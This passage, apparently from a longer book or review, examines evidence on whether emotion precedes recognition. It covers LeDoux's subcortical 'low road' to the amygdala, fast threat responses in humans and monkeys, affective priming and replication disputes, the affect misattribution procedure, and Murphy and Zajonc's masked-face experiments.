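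However, the rat still has to register that the sound resembles the one that came before the shock, and the low road seems able to carry some of that information. Fabio Bordi, in LeDoux's laboratory, found that almost all the sound-responsive cells in the lateral nucleus also responded to the shock. Many of the cells responded to a wide range of pitches, and pairing a tone with a shock could shift their tuning towards that tone. This kind of memory is crude, but one could reasonably call it recognition.

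Finer distinctions seem to need the cortex. In 1987 Theodore Jarrell and colleagues trained rabbits to expect a shock after one tone but not after another. After damage to the auditory cortex, the rabbits reacted to both. LeDoux took this as a sign that the cortex handles more complex patterns, but added that exactly when an animal needs it was poorly understood. If the low road can detect only that a tone has sounded, not which one, it fits Zajonc's description of affect as responding to gross and vague features. But it would then be a poor explanation for a preference between two irregular octagons.

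### Looking for the same route in people

The proposed subcortical route for vision runs from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, then to the pulvinar in the thalamus, and then to the amygdala. Researchers can't damage these areas in volunteers, so the human evidence is less direct.

Much of the evidence for a subcortical route to the amygdala comes from experiments with blurred faces. Blurring removes an image's high spatial frequencies, which are its fine lines and edges, and leaves its low spatial frequencies, which are its broad patches of light and dark. The nerve cells that supply the superior colliculus mostly carry coarse information, so a subcortical route should work well with blurred pictures. In 2003 Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them faces that were either blurred or reduced to fine detail.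 The amygdala responded more to fearful than to neutral expressions when the faces were blurred, but not when only the fine detail remained. A face-recognition area of the cortex responded more strongly to the fine detail.

The low-road theory predicts the amygdala's stronger response to blurred faces, but the visual cortex also receives coarse information early. The response therefore shows what kind of signal reached the amygdala, but not which route it took.

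Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex are a closer parallel to LeDoux's rats. Some can guess the emotion on a face they say they can't see, an ability called affective blindsight. One patient, T.N., had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides after two strokes. In 2005 Alan Pegna and colleagues found that T.N. guessed facial expressions better than chance but could not tell other kinds of picture apart. They also found that T.N.'s right amygdala responded to emotional faces. In 2019 Nicolas Burra and colleagues found that T.N.'s amygdala response to fearful faces depended mainly on low spatial frequencies.

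These results show that the amygdala can receive information about a face without the primary visual cortex and without the person being aware of seeing it. They don't show that the signal avoided the cortex altogether. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* (Silverstein and Ingvar, 2015) lists connections from the thalamus directly to several later visual areas, including a light one to the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain recognises objects. Such connections might survive in a patient like T.N. Such patients are also very rare, and a brain may reorganise after an injury.

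### How early the human amygdala responds

If the amygdala responds before the visual cortex could have passed it a signal, a shortcut becomes much more likely. Silverstein and Ingvar cite a magnetic recording study in which frightening stimuli activated the amygdala after about 40 to 120 milliseconds. But it is hard to locate activity that deep in the brain with sensors outside the head, so researchers may attribute a signal from somewhere else to the amygdala.

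Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by recording from electrodes inside the amygdala, which surgeons had implanted in a small group of patients with epilepsy. The response to fearful faces began to differ from the response to neutral and happy ones about 74 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That was considerably earlier than the effect of fearful expressions in the patients' visual cortex. Only the low spatial frequencies produced the early response. (A rat's 12 milliseconds is not a fair comparison, because the retina takes much longer than the ear to turn a stimulus into nerve signals.)

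These are the best human timings for the low road, but photographs of disturbing scenes did not produce the early response. The fast signal may therefore carry something like the coarse pattern of a frightened face, such as its wide-open eyes, rather than danger in general. A fast response to the walker's snake would need separate evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from monkeys. In one study, neurons in the macaque pulvinar responded selectively to snakes after 55 milliseconds. Silverstein and Ingvar, who cite the study, think this is probably too soon for the signal to have come through the cortex. Dinh and colleagues later recorded from 527 neurons in the amygdalas of two Japanese macaques. The monkeys looked at 32 photographs, four each of snakes, monkey faces, human faces, monkey hands, birds of prey, carnivores, harmless animals and simple shapes.

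Ninety-five neurons responded to at least one picture. The researchers divided the time after each picture into 50-millisecond periods and compared the pattern of firing across these neurons. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the pattern already distinguished snakes and emotional faces from the other pictures. It distinguished neutral faces in the next 50 milliseconds. The neurons also responded more to blurred snakes than to scrambled ones, so the response depended on the snake's shape and not only on its colours and contrast.

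The experiment used only two monkeys and four photographs of snakes, and the monkeys had seen the pictures repeatedly during three months of training. They were doing a matching task for fruit juice, and the experiment didn't measure whether snakes frightened them.

Carnivores and birds of prey also kill monkeys, but the early firing did not set them apart, which is odd if this activity is an evaluation. If the amygdala were registering only "dangerous", its response to these predators should have been close to its response to snakes. Perhaps evolution produced a special alarm for snakes, as the snake detection theory proposes. Even so, separating a snake from a hawk within a tenth of a second, as such a neuron does, looks much like categorising.

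### The case for many roads

In 2010 Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs published the best-known criticism of the low road in humans and other primates. They pointed out that nobody had shown a continuous working path from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala in primates. The part of the pulvinar that sends most fibres to the amygdala has extensive connections with the cortex, and they thought it probably served mainly to coordinate activity there.

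They also argued that the cortex is faster than the low-road theory assumes. Many connections skip stages, so visual signals don't have to pass through every stage in order. Silverstein and Ingvar describe the alternative as a "multiple-waves model", in which information spreads along many parallel routes and reaches areas involved in emotion by several of them.

In 2009 Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Adolphs and colleagues studied S.M., a patient who has lost the amygdala on both sides. They found that S.M. could still detect fearful faces rapidly, despite having difficulty recognising the expression as fear when given time. Some kinds of rapid threat detection therefore don't need the amygdala, so they can't depend on a shortcut to it.

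The anatomical objection has weakened since 2010. Researchers have traced the connection from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the lateral amygdala in the tree shrew, a small relative of primates, and brain imaging has shown a matching bundle of fibres in people. Pessoa and Adolphs's point about speed is harder to dismiss. Neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex can begin to fire about 40 milliseconds after a picture appears. A cortical shortcut would have to be very quick to produce a response in the pulvinar at 55 milliseconds, but it would have more time to produce a response at 74 milliseconds, at least in a monkey. The experiment with gratings that Duncan and Barrett cited suggests that the visual cortex can itself respond to learned value within about 50 milliseconds.

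Silverstein and Ingvar proposed a compromise with five routes. They kept the low road and added four routes through the visual cortex, which split at the inferior temporal cortex:

- one directly to the amygdala;
- one through the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to compute how rewarding or punishing something is;
- two through the parietal and then the prefrontal cortex, one of which excites the amygdala while the other regulates it.

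They estimated that longer routes take more time, and suggested experiments to check the estimates. Their hypothesis is based on wiring and path lengths, so it shows that fast cortical routes are possible but not how much they contribute.

Experiments on attention have not settled the matter. In 2001 Vuilleumier and colleagues asked people to compare two houses and ignore two faces, and the amygdala still responded more to fearful faces than to neutral ones. Pessoa and colleagues found that the response shrank when people had to concentrate on a difficult judgement about bars. If the response depends on attention, it probably depends on the cortex too.

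In *Neural Substrates of Attentional Control During Emotional Processing*, Malsert, Rochas and colleagues (2026) used magnetic pulses to disturb the right frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps direct attention, and then repeated the house-and-face task. In the 20 people treated this way, the amygdala's response to fearful faces stayed the same or increased, while the cortical face area's response to neutral faces changed. Another 20 people received pulses at the top of the head and showed no significant change. This suggests that the amygdala depends less on voluntary attention than Pessoa thought. But the pulses left the visual cortex working, so the signal could still have reached the amygdala through it. Malsert and colleagues say there is no consensus on how much each route contributes.

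The case for affective primacy depends on what the signal to the amygdala contains, but both sides have mostly argued about whether it takes a cortical or subcortical route. The route may matter less to Zajonc's argument than it first appears. A fast cortical route could still deliver a coarse "bad" signal before the brain had identified the object, and a subcortical route could deliver a rough categorisation, as the snake neurons in the pulvinar seem to.

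### Tests with sounds and conditioned faces in 2026

LeDoux's original discovery concerned an auditory route, but until recently nobody had established that people have it. Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear*, looked for it in brain scans of 200 healthy young adults. They used tractography, which infers the course of nerve fibres from how water moves along them, and found a tract running from the auditory midbrain through the auditory thalamus to the amygdala.

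People with denser fibres in this tract were better at understanding words in noise and reported more fear and anxiety over the previous week. The density of the ordinary tract from the thalamus to the auditory cortex was related to hearing but not to fearfulness. Tractography can't show which way signals travel or whether the fibres connect with cells at either end. The dataset also contained no test of emotional responses to sound, and anxious feelings over a week are very different from a reaction that takes a few hundredths of a second.

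A second study from the same group measured such reactions. Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026), in *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, reasoned that the auditory low road might favour sounds whose loudness fluctuates rapidly, as it does in a scream. They played 28 people wordless male and female voices whose loudness fluctuated either quickly or slowly. An unpleasant burst of noise sometimes followed the female voice for half the people and the male voice for the other half. The participants only had to say whether each voice came from the left or the right.

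The brain's electrical response changed between 30 and 78 milliseconds after the voice began, and the increase was greatest for the threatening voice with fast fluctuations. The researchers had also recorded responses to the same voices before any noise followed them, so a difference in the sounds themselves can't easily explain the result. This makes it more useful than an early response to snakes or fearful faces.

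The closer analysis was less clear. The researchers isolated the P50, a brain wave that peaks at around 50 milliseconds, to estimate the timing better. The P50 grew for rapidly fluctuating voices once the conditioning began, but it grew as much for the safe voice as for the threatening one. Cinca-Tomás and colleagues interpret this as a response to the threatening phase of the experiment, but it could equally mean that people who expect a nasty noise become more alert to any harsh sound, which would not require them to evaluate the individual voice.

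The pupil measurements raise a similar doubt. Pupils were smaller for the threatening, rapidly fluctuating voice from the moment it began until 180 milliseconds later, but a pupil normally takes about 200 milliseconds to react even to a flash of light. The method may have given the wrong start time for the effect, since the researchers warn that it can do this with brain waves. Clear differences between threatening and safe voices appeared at both speeds much later, after about 620 milliseconds in the brain and 740 in the pupils.

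In a separate group, people with a denser tract between the right auditory thalamus and the amygdala had a stronger amygdala response to the threatening voice, again only when its fluctuations were fast. Neither the left tract nor the tract to the auditory cortex showed this relation. This makes a working auditory low road in humans more plausible, although the brain scans can't show how quickly the signal arrived.

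Weidner, Götze and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with vision in *Distinct Visual Pathways of Threat Retrieval in Fear‐Conditioned Faces*. They showed 68 people four men's faces with neutral expressions. A loud burst of noise followed two of the faces half the time. The participants then saw all four faces again, either blurred or with only the fine detail left. If coarse signals take a fast route that can learn new threats, blurred versions of the faces paired with noise should produce the largest early responses.

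They did in the visual cortex, between 90 and 130 milliseconds, but only in the left hemisphere. The skin conductance response was larger for threatening than for safe faces, and blurring did not affect it. The difference between threatening and safe faces was greater when people saw them for a full second than for a tenth of a second. People with larger early brain responses to the threatening faces did not have larger skin conductance responses to them.

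Weidner and colleagues had predicted that blurred threatening faces would produce the most sweating, so this result counts against a single low road that drives both early vision and bodily arousal. It is not decisive, because skin conductance takes a second or more to change, so slower signals could hide a fast one, and a faulty electrode meant losing the skin recordings of the first 37 people tested. The early brain response was also recorded over the visual cortex, after dozens of presentations of the same four faces, so the cortex may have learned to respond more strongly to some of them.

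### LeDoux's revision and the meaning of a fast response

Even in 1994, LeDoux did not think the low road produces the feeling of fear by itself. Flies and snails can learn to react to a signal that predicts shock, but few people credit them with much conscious experience. He defined fear as a state of awareness that arises when an animal with a sufficiently advanced brain reacts to danger. In 2000 he wrote that his research treated the "fear system" as circuits that detect and respond to danger, not as the source of the feeling.

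LeDoux kept using the term "fear system", which made the distinction easy to miss. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he proposed that researchers speak of threat conditioning and defensive circuits, and keep "fear" for the conscious feeling. In 2017 he and the philosopher Richard Brown argued that this feeling arises in the cortex when a person represents themselves as being in danger. In their view, the amygdala's activity can contribute to the feeling but isn't enough to produce it, and may not even be necessary.

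On this theory, the low road might make the walker jump, but the fear comes afterwards and depends on cognition. The scientist who supplied the most persuasive mechanism for affective primacy ended up with a view of emotion close to Lazarus's. Zajonc's claim about affect can still be true if an unfelt defensive reaction counts as affect, but it then does not imply that feelings come first.

Evidence from patients supports part of the revision. S.M. has reported no fear in frightening situations since losing the amygdala, and electrical stimulation of the amygdala has made some patients with epilepsy afraid, so the amygdala clearly matters to the feeling. But in 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave S.M. and two similar patients air rich in carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked, so people can feel intense fear without an amygdala. Michael Fanselow,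 who also studies learned fear in rodents, disputes LeDoux's separation of feeling from defence and argues that the same circuits produce both.

An early response in the amygdala is not necessarily an evaluation either. The amygdala also responds to happy faces, and some of its neurons in monkeys fire more for fruit juice than for salt water. If it responds differently to fearful and neutral faces after 74 milliseconds, it has received information that distinguishes them, but that could just be the shape of the eyes. To show that the response reflects value, an experimenter has to change what a stimulus means without changing the stimulus, and find that the response changes too. LeDoux's rat experiments did this, because the same tone produced a new response after the shocks. In people, the best attempt so far used conditioned voices, but the early effect did not clearly differ between the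 threatening voice and the safe one.

Even a clear early evaluation would not show that evaluation came before recognition, because the visual system can also categorise objects very quickly and none of these experiments measured when the participants recognised the face or the voice. The rats without an auditory cortex learned to fear a tone without the part of the brain that normally identifies it, so the order matters less for them, but they only had to react to a single tone.

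## Affective priming with visible primes, from 1986

Zajonc's claim that affect is inescapable implies that people evaluate things automatically. Psychologists who studied language already had a way to test whether one word automatically brings another to mind. In the 1970s they found that people confirm more quickly that "nurse" is a real word if they have just seen "doctor". In 1986 Russell Fazio and three colleagues adapted this method to test whether the name of a thing also brings to mind a person's evaluation of it. They showed one word, the prime, shortly before another, the target, and timed the response to the target. Affective priming is a change in that response caused by the valence of the prime.

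### One trial

Fazio (2001), in *On the automatic activation of associated evaluations*, describes the task. A trial went roughly like this:

1. The word "cockroach" appears, and the participant has to remember it.
2. The adjective "disgusting" appears 300 milliseconds after "cockroach" did. Psychologists call this interval the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA.
3. The participant presses a key as fast as possible to say whether the adjective means something good or something bad.
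4. The participant says "cockroach" aloud.

Nobody asks what the participant thinks of cockroaches. The experimenter finds out by comparing response times. Suppose one person produces these averages, in milliseconds (the figures are invented):

| Prime | Target "appealing" | Target "disgusting" |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 560 | 640 |
| Cockroach | 610 | 590 |

The prime and target match in valence in two cells, puppy with "appealing" and cockroach with "disgusting", which average 575 milliseconds. The two mismatched cells average 625. The priming effect is the difference, 50 milliseconds. Even if "disgusting" is slow to read, that can't explain the effect, because each average includes the word once.

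Fazio and colleagues found effects of this kind in three experiments, but only when the adjective quickly followed the prime. Matching primes sped up responses when the adjective appeared 300 milliseconds after the prime's onset, but made no difference at 1,000 milliseconds. If people had been deliberately considering their opinion of the prime, the extra time should have helped them. They also had no reason to consider it, because a good prime was equally likely to precede a good or a bad adjective.

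The effect also depended on how strong the person's attitude was. In the first two experiments, the researchers timed participants as they judged a long list of things good or bad. Later, as primes, the things a person had judged fastest produced the effect, but the things they had judged slowest did not. For the third experiment, the researchers chose things that nearly everyone agreed about but took a while to judge. Participants rated half of these repeatedly, and that half then produced more priming than the rest, which still produced some. Fazio viewed an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation, and concluded that stronger links are more likely to work automatically.

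### The dispute with Bargh

John Bargh, Shelly Chaiken and colleagues thought automatic evaluation was much more general. In 1992 they reported priming from things people had no especially strong attitudes about. Bargh later argued that we unconsciously sort everything we meet into good and bad, whatever we are trying to do at the time. This is close to what Zajonc believed.

Chaiken and Bargh suspected that strong attitudes primed more than weak ones in 1986 only because participants had just stated their attitudes. They tested this in 1993 by waiting two days between the rating and the priming. After the delay, weak attitudes primed as much as strong ones. But the evidence that the delay caused this result was not statistically significant (*p* = .11). Fazio also saw no reason why recent thought should help strong attitudes more than weak ones. He cited an experiment in which people's speed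 in evaluating things such as snakes, puppies and hot fudge sundaes predicted the amount of priming three months later. By Fazio's account, both sides came to agree that stronger attitudes prime more. They still disagreed about whether weak ones reliably prime at all.

Bargh also objected that asking people to answer "good" or "bad" encourages them to think in those terms. Bargh, Chaiken and colleagues (1996), in *The Automatic Evaluation Effect*, therefore asked people only to read the target aloud. People again responded faster after a matching prime, for both weak and strong attitudes. If this was right, people evaluate what they see even when they have no reason to.

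### Spreading activation or conflicting responses

Whether to expect priming when people read aloud depends on how priming works. In one explanation, activation spreads through memory: "cockroach" activates the idea of badness, which makes it easier to read "disgusting", a word that means little more than "bad". In the other explanation, the prime prepares a response. "Cockroach" makes the participant ready to press the "bad" key, and if the target is "appealing", they must hold that response back. The same kind of conflict slows people down when they name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green.

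In both explanations, people evaluate the prime automatically, but the predictions differ when the task changes. If priming comes from conflicting responses, it should disappear when the answers are no longer "good" and "bad". Klinger and colleagues tested this in 2000, using primes too brief to see. When people had to evaluate the target, they made more errors on pairs that differed in valence, such as "rat" and "bunny". When they had to say whether the target was animate or inanimate, valence made no difference, but they made more errors if one word was animate and the other was not.

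Dirk Wentura found a further sign of conflict. If "death" comes before "wise", a participant has to suppress "bad" to answer "good". Wentura reasoned that this should make "bad" harder to produce on the next trial, and participants were slower to respond when the next target was a negative word such as "lonely".

Spreading activation predicts priming even when no responses can conflict. In an experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, a block of dots hid the target word and gradually disappeared, and people identified the word sooner after a matching prime. Fazio thought that both spreading activation and response conflict were probably at work, and that spreading activation mattered most for targets like "disgusting" that are nearly synonyms of "bad". Reading the target aloud is a similar test, because "puppy" does not prepare anyone to say a particular word. Conflict therefore can't explain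 why people would read "disgusting" more slowly after "puppy". If Bargh's result was reliable, something like spreading activation had to be involved.

### A joint test by opponents

Christoph Klauer and Jochen Musch tried five times to repeat Bargh's result and failed each time. Jack Glaser and Mahzarin Banaji found the reverse with extreme primes: people read words faster when the prime had the opposite valence. The effect seemed more dependable when the primes were pictures. In 2008 Adriaan Spruyt and Dirk Hermans reported that 46 people read words about 4 milliseconds faster after pictures of the same valence.

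Klauer, who had several unpublished failures of his own, then joined Spruyt and Manuel Becker to repeat the 2008 experiment. They registered their main analysis before collecting the data, so neither side could choose one that suited it afterwards. They first examined the original materials, and *Evaluative Priming in the Pronunciation Task* reports that some of the words described some of the pictures. The word "tumour" could follow a photograph of a huge tumour, and "romance" could follow a bride or a rose. These pairs matched in meaning as well as valence, and everyone agreed that related meanings speed up reading.

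Raters judged how well each of the 2,400 possible pairs fitted together. When the researchers removed the 233 closest pairs from the 2008 data, the priming effect fell from 4.0 to 1.8 milliseconds and was no longer significant. To check that their equipment could detect priming, they also tested 20 people with related words such as "mother" and "father", and found an effect of 10 milliseconds.

The main experiment had 198 participants in three equal groups. One group saw the original materials, another saw them without the 233 pairs, and the third saw beautiful and ugly landscapes followed by words for human traits, such as "punctual" and "greedy". Priming averaged 0.9 milliseconds, which was not significant. Combining these results with the 2008 data and a further replication gave a statistically significant effect of about 1.5 milliseconds, but it too lost significance without the most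 closely related pairs.

The same three researchers also tested Spruyt's idea that priming occurs in reading aloud if people are paying attention to valence. Participants evaluated words on three-quarters of the trials and read them aloud on the rest. The original experiment had found strong priming, but the replication found no reliable effect among the 40 people in the relevant group, though a small effect could still exist. Despite these failures in particular experiments, a 2013 meta-analysis by Herring and colleagues did find priming across studies of reading aloud and picture naming. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in good-or-bad tasks. The meta-analysis also found signs that null results had gone unpublished.

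### Valence against category

The problem with "tumour" is a general one. Good things tend to have other features in common, so a priming effect that looks affective may come from some other shared meaning. Storbeck and Robinson's 2004 paper, *Preferences and Inferences in Encoding Visual Objects*, addressed this by varying valence and category separately. For instance, "puppy" and "smooth" are both pleasant, but one is an animal and the other a texture.

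In the first two studies, the prime appeared for 200 milliseconds and the target followed 100 milliseconds later. The first used animals and religious words, and participants only judged whether the target was a real word. The second used animals and textures, and participants judged whether the target was good or bad, a task that should favour affective priming. The third used the same task and words as the second, but only one category at a time. In the fourth, the target word appeared over a photograph of a dog, rabbit, spider or snake, and in the fifth, both prime and target were photographs.

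| Study | People | Task | Gain when the category matched | Gain when only valence matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | Real word or not | 12 ms | None |
| 2 | 43 | Good or bad | 35 ms | None |
| 3 | 11 | Good or bad, one category at a time | Not varied | Significant |
| 4 | 18 | Real word or not; good or bad | 86 ms; 74 ms | None |
| 5 | 41 | Which animal; good or bad | 27 ms; 39 ms | None |

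Affective priming appeared only in the third study, where category did not vary. Storbeck and Robinson concluded that people first sort things by kind, and may stop there if knowing the kind is enough. They therefore thought it unlikely that a crude judgement of good or bad comes before the analysis of meaning.

The results are strong evidence against Bargh's view that people evaluate everything regardless of their goals, at least if those evaluations should produce priming. They are weaker evidence about whether evaluation comes first, because a quick evaluation of the prime could have come first without affecting the response. The comparison in the picture studies was also uneven. A category match put the word "snake" on a picture of a snake, so the word and picture meant nearly the same thing, whereas a match in valence alone put "snake" on a picture of a spider. Zajonc found the same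 problem in Nakashima's experiment. The only study to find affective priming had 11 participants.

Later results are mixed. Hu and Liu (2019), in *The Affective Meaning of Words is Constrained by the Conceptual Meaning*, had Chinese students decide whether targets were real words, with each target appearing only 50 milliseconds after the onset of its prime. Pairs that matched in valence produced priming if they were closely related, like "happiness" and "bride", but not if they were only weakly related, like "shabby" and "wolf". In a second experiment, closely related pairs produced priming whether they matched in valence ("beautiful" and "pretty") or not ("cowardly" and "brave"). Hu and Liu infer that a word's conceptual meaning limits its affective meaning. A simpler reading is that all the priming they found came from related meanings, not valence. However, they also cite experiments by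 Hermans and colleagues that found affective priming between unrelated words, including in the same kind of task.

### The affect misattribution procedure

A second kind of priming task measures what people answer instead of how fast they answer. Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005), in *An inkblot for attitudes*, introduced the affect misattribution procedure, adapted from an experiment with hidden primes that Murphy and Zajonc published in 1993. In the trial described in Payne's *Affect Misattribution Paradigm*, a photograph appears for 75 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 125 and a Chinese character for 100. The participant has to ignore the photograph and say whether the character is pleasant or unpleasant. If someone calls 65 per cent of the characters pleasant after pleasant photographs and 45 per cent after unpleasant ones, the effect is the difference, 0.20.

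The theory is that the photograph arouses a faint feeling, which people mistake for a reaction to the character. The effect in *An inkblot for attitudes* was strong with both fast and slow presentation, and was related to people's political attitudes and voting intentions. Warning people not to let the photographs influence them did not reduce the effect. Payne and colleagues suggested that people couldn't prevent the influence because they were unaware of it.

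Bar-Anan and Nosek doubted this. In *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, they found larger effects among people who said they had rated the photographs on purpose. Payne and colleagues replied in 2013 that people make up such intentions afterwards to explain their answers. In one of their experiments, a version of the task that let people skip trials produced about the same effect as the standard one.

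Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023), in *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness*, instead asked people after each trial whether the photograph had influenced them. The effect was larger on trials where they said it had. FORRT's *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, an entry in a register of replications, records that Hughes and colleagues also failed to repeat the result with skipping, as the standard version now produced the larger effect. In one group of 27 people in *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, when people reported an influence, 92 per cent of responses were "pleasant" after positive primes and 4.5 per cent after negative ones. When they reported none, the figures were 79 and 77 per cent.

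Sorting trials this way can mislead, though. A person who sees a puppy and then calls the character pleasant may notice the match and infer that the puppy influenced them. Matching trials would then collect in the "influenced" group even if the person wasn't aware of any influence at the time. Seven later experiments, with 2,350 people, support this explanation. People were more likely to report an influence on matching trials even when they were judging somebody else's answer, and even when the photograph came after the answer and so couldn't have affected it. The reports are therefore poor evidence that awareness produces the effect, but these experiments don't prove that people are unaware of the influence.

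The photographs also may not work by arousing a feeling. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that people turn the task into a yes-or-no question, "Is it pleasant?", and treat a positive photograph as a "yes". In three preregistered experiments, small changes to the response options cancelled or reversed the effect. The options should have mattered much less if people were simply transferring a pleasant feeling to the character. People can also resist the influence to some extent. In *Watch the target! Effects in the affective misattribution procedure become weaker*, Eder and Deutsch (2015) led participants to believe that each nonsense target was a real word they could get right or wrong, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

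### What a readable word can show

Affective priming with visible words can't show that affect comes before identification, because the word "cockroach" doesn't itself look unpleasant. "Snake" and "snack" look alike, and only someone who can tell them apart has a reason to react to them differently. In 1998 Jan De Houwer and colleagues taught people the translations of some supposedly Turkish words, which then worked as primes. The words must have got their valence from the meanings people had learned.

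An SOA of 300 milliseconds doesn't show when the evaluation happened, either. Participants can keep processing the prime until they press the key several hundred milliseconds later, so they have plenty of time to identify and evaluate it in either order. The same is true of photographs. Hermans and colleagues found that smells a person liked or disliked sped up responses to words of the same valence. Smells seem more promising for Zajonc because people can dislike a smell without being able to identify it, but the result would support affective primacy only if participants had not recognised the smells, and a priming effect can't establish that.

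The experiments show that people can retrieve the value of a familiar thing within a fraction of a second, without being asked to and when it doesn't help them. Fazio set out to demonstrate this, and it fits Lazarus's view that appraisal can be automatic just as well as it fits Zajonc's view. The retrieval happens most reliably when people are already thinking about good and bad.

People may retrieve knowledge more than affect. Someone can know that cockroaches are disgusting without feeling disgust at the word. Rohr and Wentura (2022), in *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition*, review the evidence and conclude that primes mainly activate this "cold" kind of valence. Feelings do influence priming. For instance, it disappeared when people were sad, and when experimenters stopped them from using the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. But sadness may just make associations in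 memory spread less easily, so these results don't show that the prime itself aroused a feeling.

Rohr and Wentura also argue that people routinely categorise things by meaning and evaluate them only when the context makes valence important, a view they call "at odds with affective primacy". The finding undermines Zajonc's claim that affect is inescapable. It is weaker evidence against the claim that affect can occur without recognition, because participants in these experiments could nearly always recognise the prime.

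## Affective priming with hidden primes, from 1993

To test whether affect can occur without recognition, experimenters have to stop people recognising the prime while still letting it influence them. They usually do this by masking, in which the prime appears for a few thousandths of a second and a second image immediately replaces it, interrupting the brain's processing of the first. People typically say they saw only the second image.

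Murphy and Zajonc (1993) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*. They reasoned that if affect needs less information than recognition, a hidden face should make people like or dislike whatever comes next, while other kinds of hidden information should have no effect.

### Smiles and scowls

In the first experiment, 32 students rated how much they liked 45 Chinese ideographs on a scale from 1 to 5. A photograph of a smiling or scowling face came before 20 of them, and a random polygon or nothing came before the rest. Ten ideographs appeared twice, once after a person's smile and once after the same person's scowl, so the results can't be due to some ideographs or faces being more attractive than others.

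Sixteen students saw each face for 4 milliseconds, followed by an ideograph that masked it. The other 16 saw each face for one second and were told to rate only the ideograph. Murphy and Zajonc used slide projectors with fast shutters because a monitor that refreshes 60 times a second can't show an image for less than about 17 milliseconds.

None of the students in the first group reported noticing a face, but they rated the ten ideographs 3.46 on average after hidden smiles and 2.70 after hidden scowls, compared with 3.06 for ideographs that followed a polygon or nothing. Students who could see the faces gave average ratings of 3.02 after smiles and 3.28 after scowls, a difference that was not significant and ran in the opposite direction.

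Perhaps the second group resented an obvious attempt to sway their tastes. To test this, Murphy and Zajonc asked 32 new students whether each ideograph stood for something good or something bad, a question that seemed to have a right answer. Again, only the hidden faces shifted the ratings.

Their own explanation was that a longer look dilutes the effect of the expression. A 4-millisecond glimpse conveys only the smile or scowl, whereas a full second also reveals the person's hair, complexion and attractiveness, which may create the opposite impression. To support this, they compared the three most attractive faces with the three least attractive and found that attractiveness affected the ratings only when people could see the faces.

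The figures from the second experiment don't fit this explanation well, though. Visible smiles produced average ratings of 3.81 when the face was one of the three most attractive and 3.31 when it was one of the three least attractive, but the average for all ten smiles was only 2.84. The four smiles in the middle must therefore have averaged about 1.8, lower than the 2.31 for unattractive people scowling. Dilution can't explain why moderately attractive people's smiles would produce such low ratings.

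### The reversal

Murphy and Zajonc ran three more experiments with primes that were not obviously good or bad. In one, people guessed whether an ideograph stood for something large, like a house, or small, like a mouse. In another, they judged how symmetrical the ideograph itself was, and in the last they guessed whether it stood for something masculine or feminine. Each experiment had 16 people in each exposure condition.

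| Judgement of the ideograph | Primes compared | Hidden, 4 ms | Visible, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Smile / scowl | 3.46 / 2.70 | 3.02 / 3.28 |
| Good or bad | Smile / scowl | 3.28 / 2.61 | 2.84 / 2.77 |
| Size | Large / small shape | 3.93 / 3.87 | 4.01 / 3.05 |
| Symmetry | Symmetrical / jagged shape | 2.09 / 2.13 | 2.28 / 2.09 |
| Femininity | Woman's / man's neutral face | 2.67 / 2.66 | 3.19 / 2.74 |

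Murphy and Zajonc concluded that the brain registers good and bad first. They thought this early reaction was not yet attached to anything, so it could "spill over" onto the ideograph. Once people have seen the face properly, they know what they are reacting to. The results also count against three other explanations. Hiding a prime cannot simply weaken it, because not every effect in the table is smaller in the hidden column. Smiles and scowls cannot just be stronger primes than shapes, because then they should have worked at least as well when people could see them. The femininity experiment makes it unlikely that the brain gives priority to everything about a face.

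Murphy and Zajonc considered the alternative that a smile merely brings the category "good" to mind. In that case, they argued, a large square should have brought "large" to mind just as easily under the same conditions. But this assumes that the mask hid both equally well, and their own tests suggest that it didn't. People could tell hidden smiles from hidden scowls somewhat more often than chance, but with large and small shapes they averaged 5.97 correct out of 12, almost exactly what guessing would give. The smiles may have been easier to see, which is the problem Zajonc had found in Nakashima's experiment. A smile often shows the teeth, which make a bright patch. The women's longer hair, meant to make the sexes easy to distinguish, may hardly have stood out against the black background of the photographs.

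### What the awareness test measured

After the ratings, everyone in the first experiment took a test of awareness. A face appeared for 4 milliseconds, an ideograph masked it, and two faces then appeared side by side. People had to pick the one they had just been shown. They averaged 5.78 correct out of 12, and guessing would average 6. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5.4 to 6.2, so on average people barely recognised the faces, if at all.

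The scores varied less than would be expected from guessing. Guessing on twelve pairs would give a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the published statistics imply about 1.1, and nobody scored above 8. One innocent explanation is that most people chose the same face from each pair, perhaps the more striking one, whether or not it had been the prime. If so, the test would have been poor at detecting faint impressions.

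A more serious limitation is that both faces in a pair had the same expression. The test measured whether participants could recognise the person, but the priming depended on whether the person was smiling. Someone who saw only a flash of teeth would therefore have scored at chance.

Murphy and Zajonc had kept the expression constant because they expected people to register it. They varied it in a sixth experiment, with 64 people. When one face smiled and the other scowled, people averaged 7.19 correct out of 12, or 60 per cent. When the expressions matched, they averaged 5.47, and pairing a man's face with a woman's didn't improve the score.

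Murphy and Zajonc took this as further support for affective primacy. But it also means that people had usable information about the expression, so they did not meet the usual objective standard for unawareness, which is performance at chance. They do count as unaware by a subjective standard, since people in the earlier tests kept saying that they couldn't see anything. However, they may only have meant that they saw nothing they would confidently call a face.

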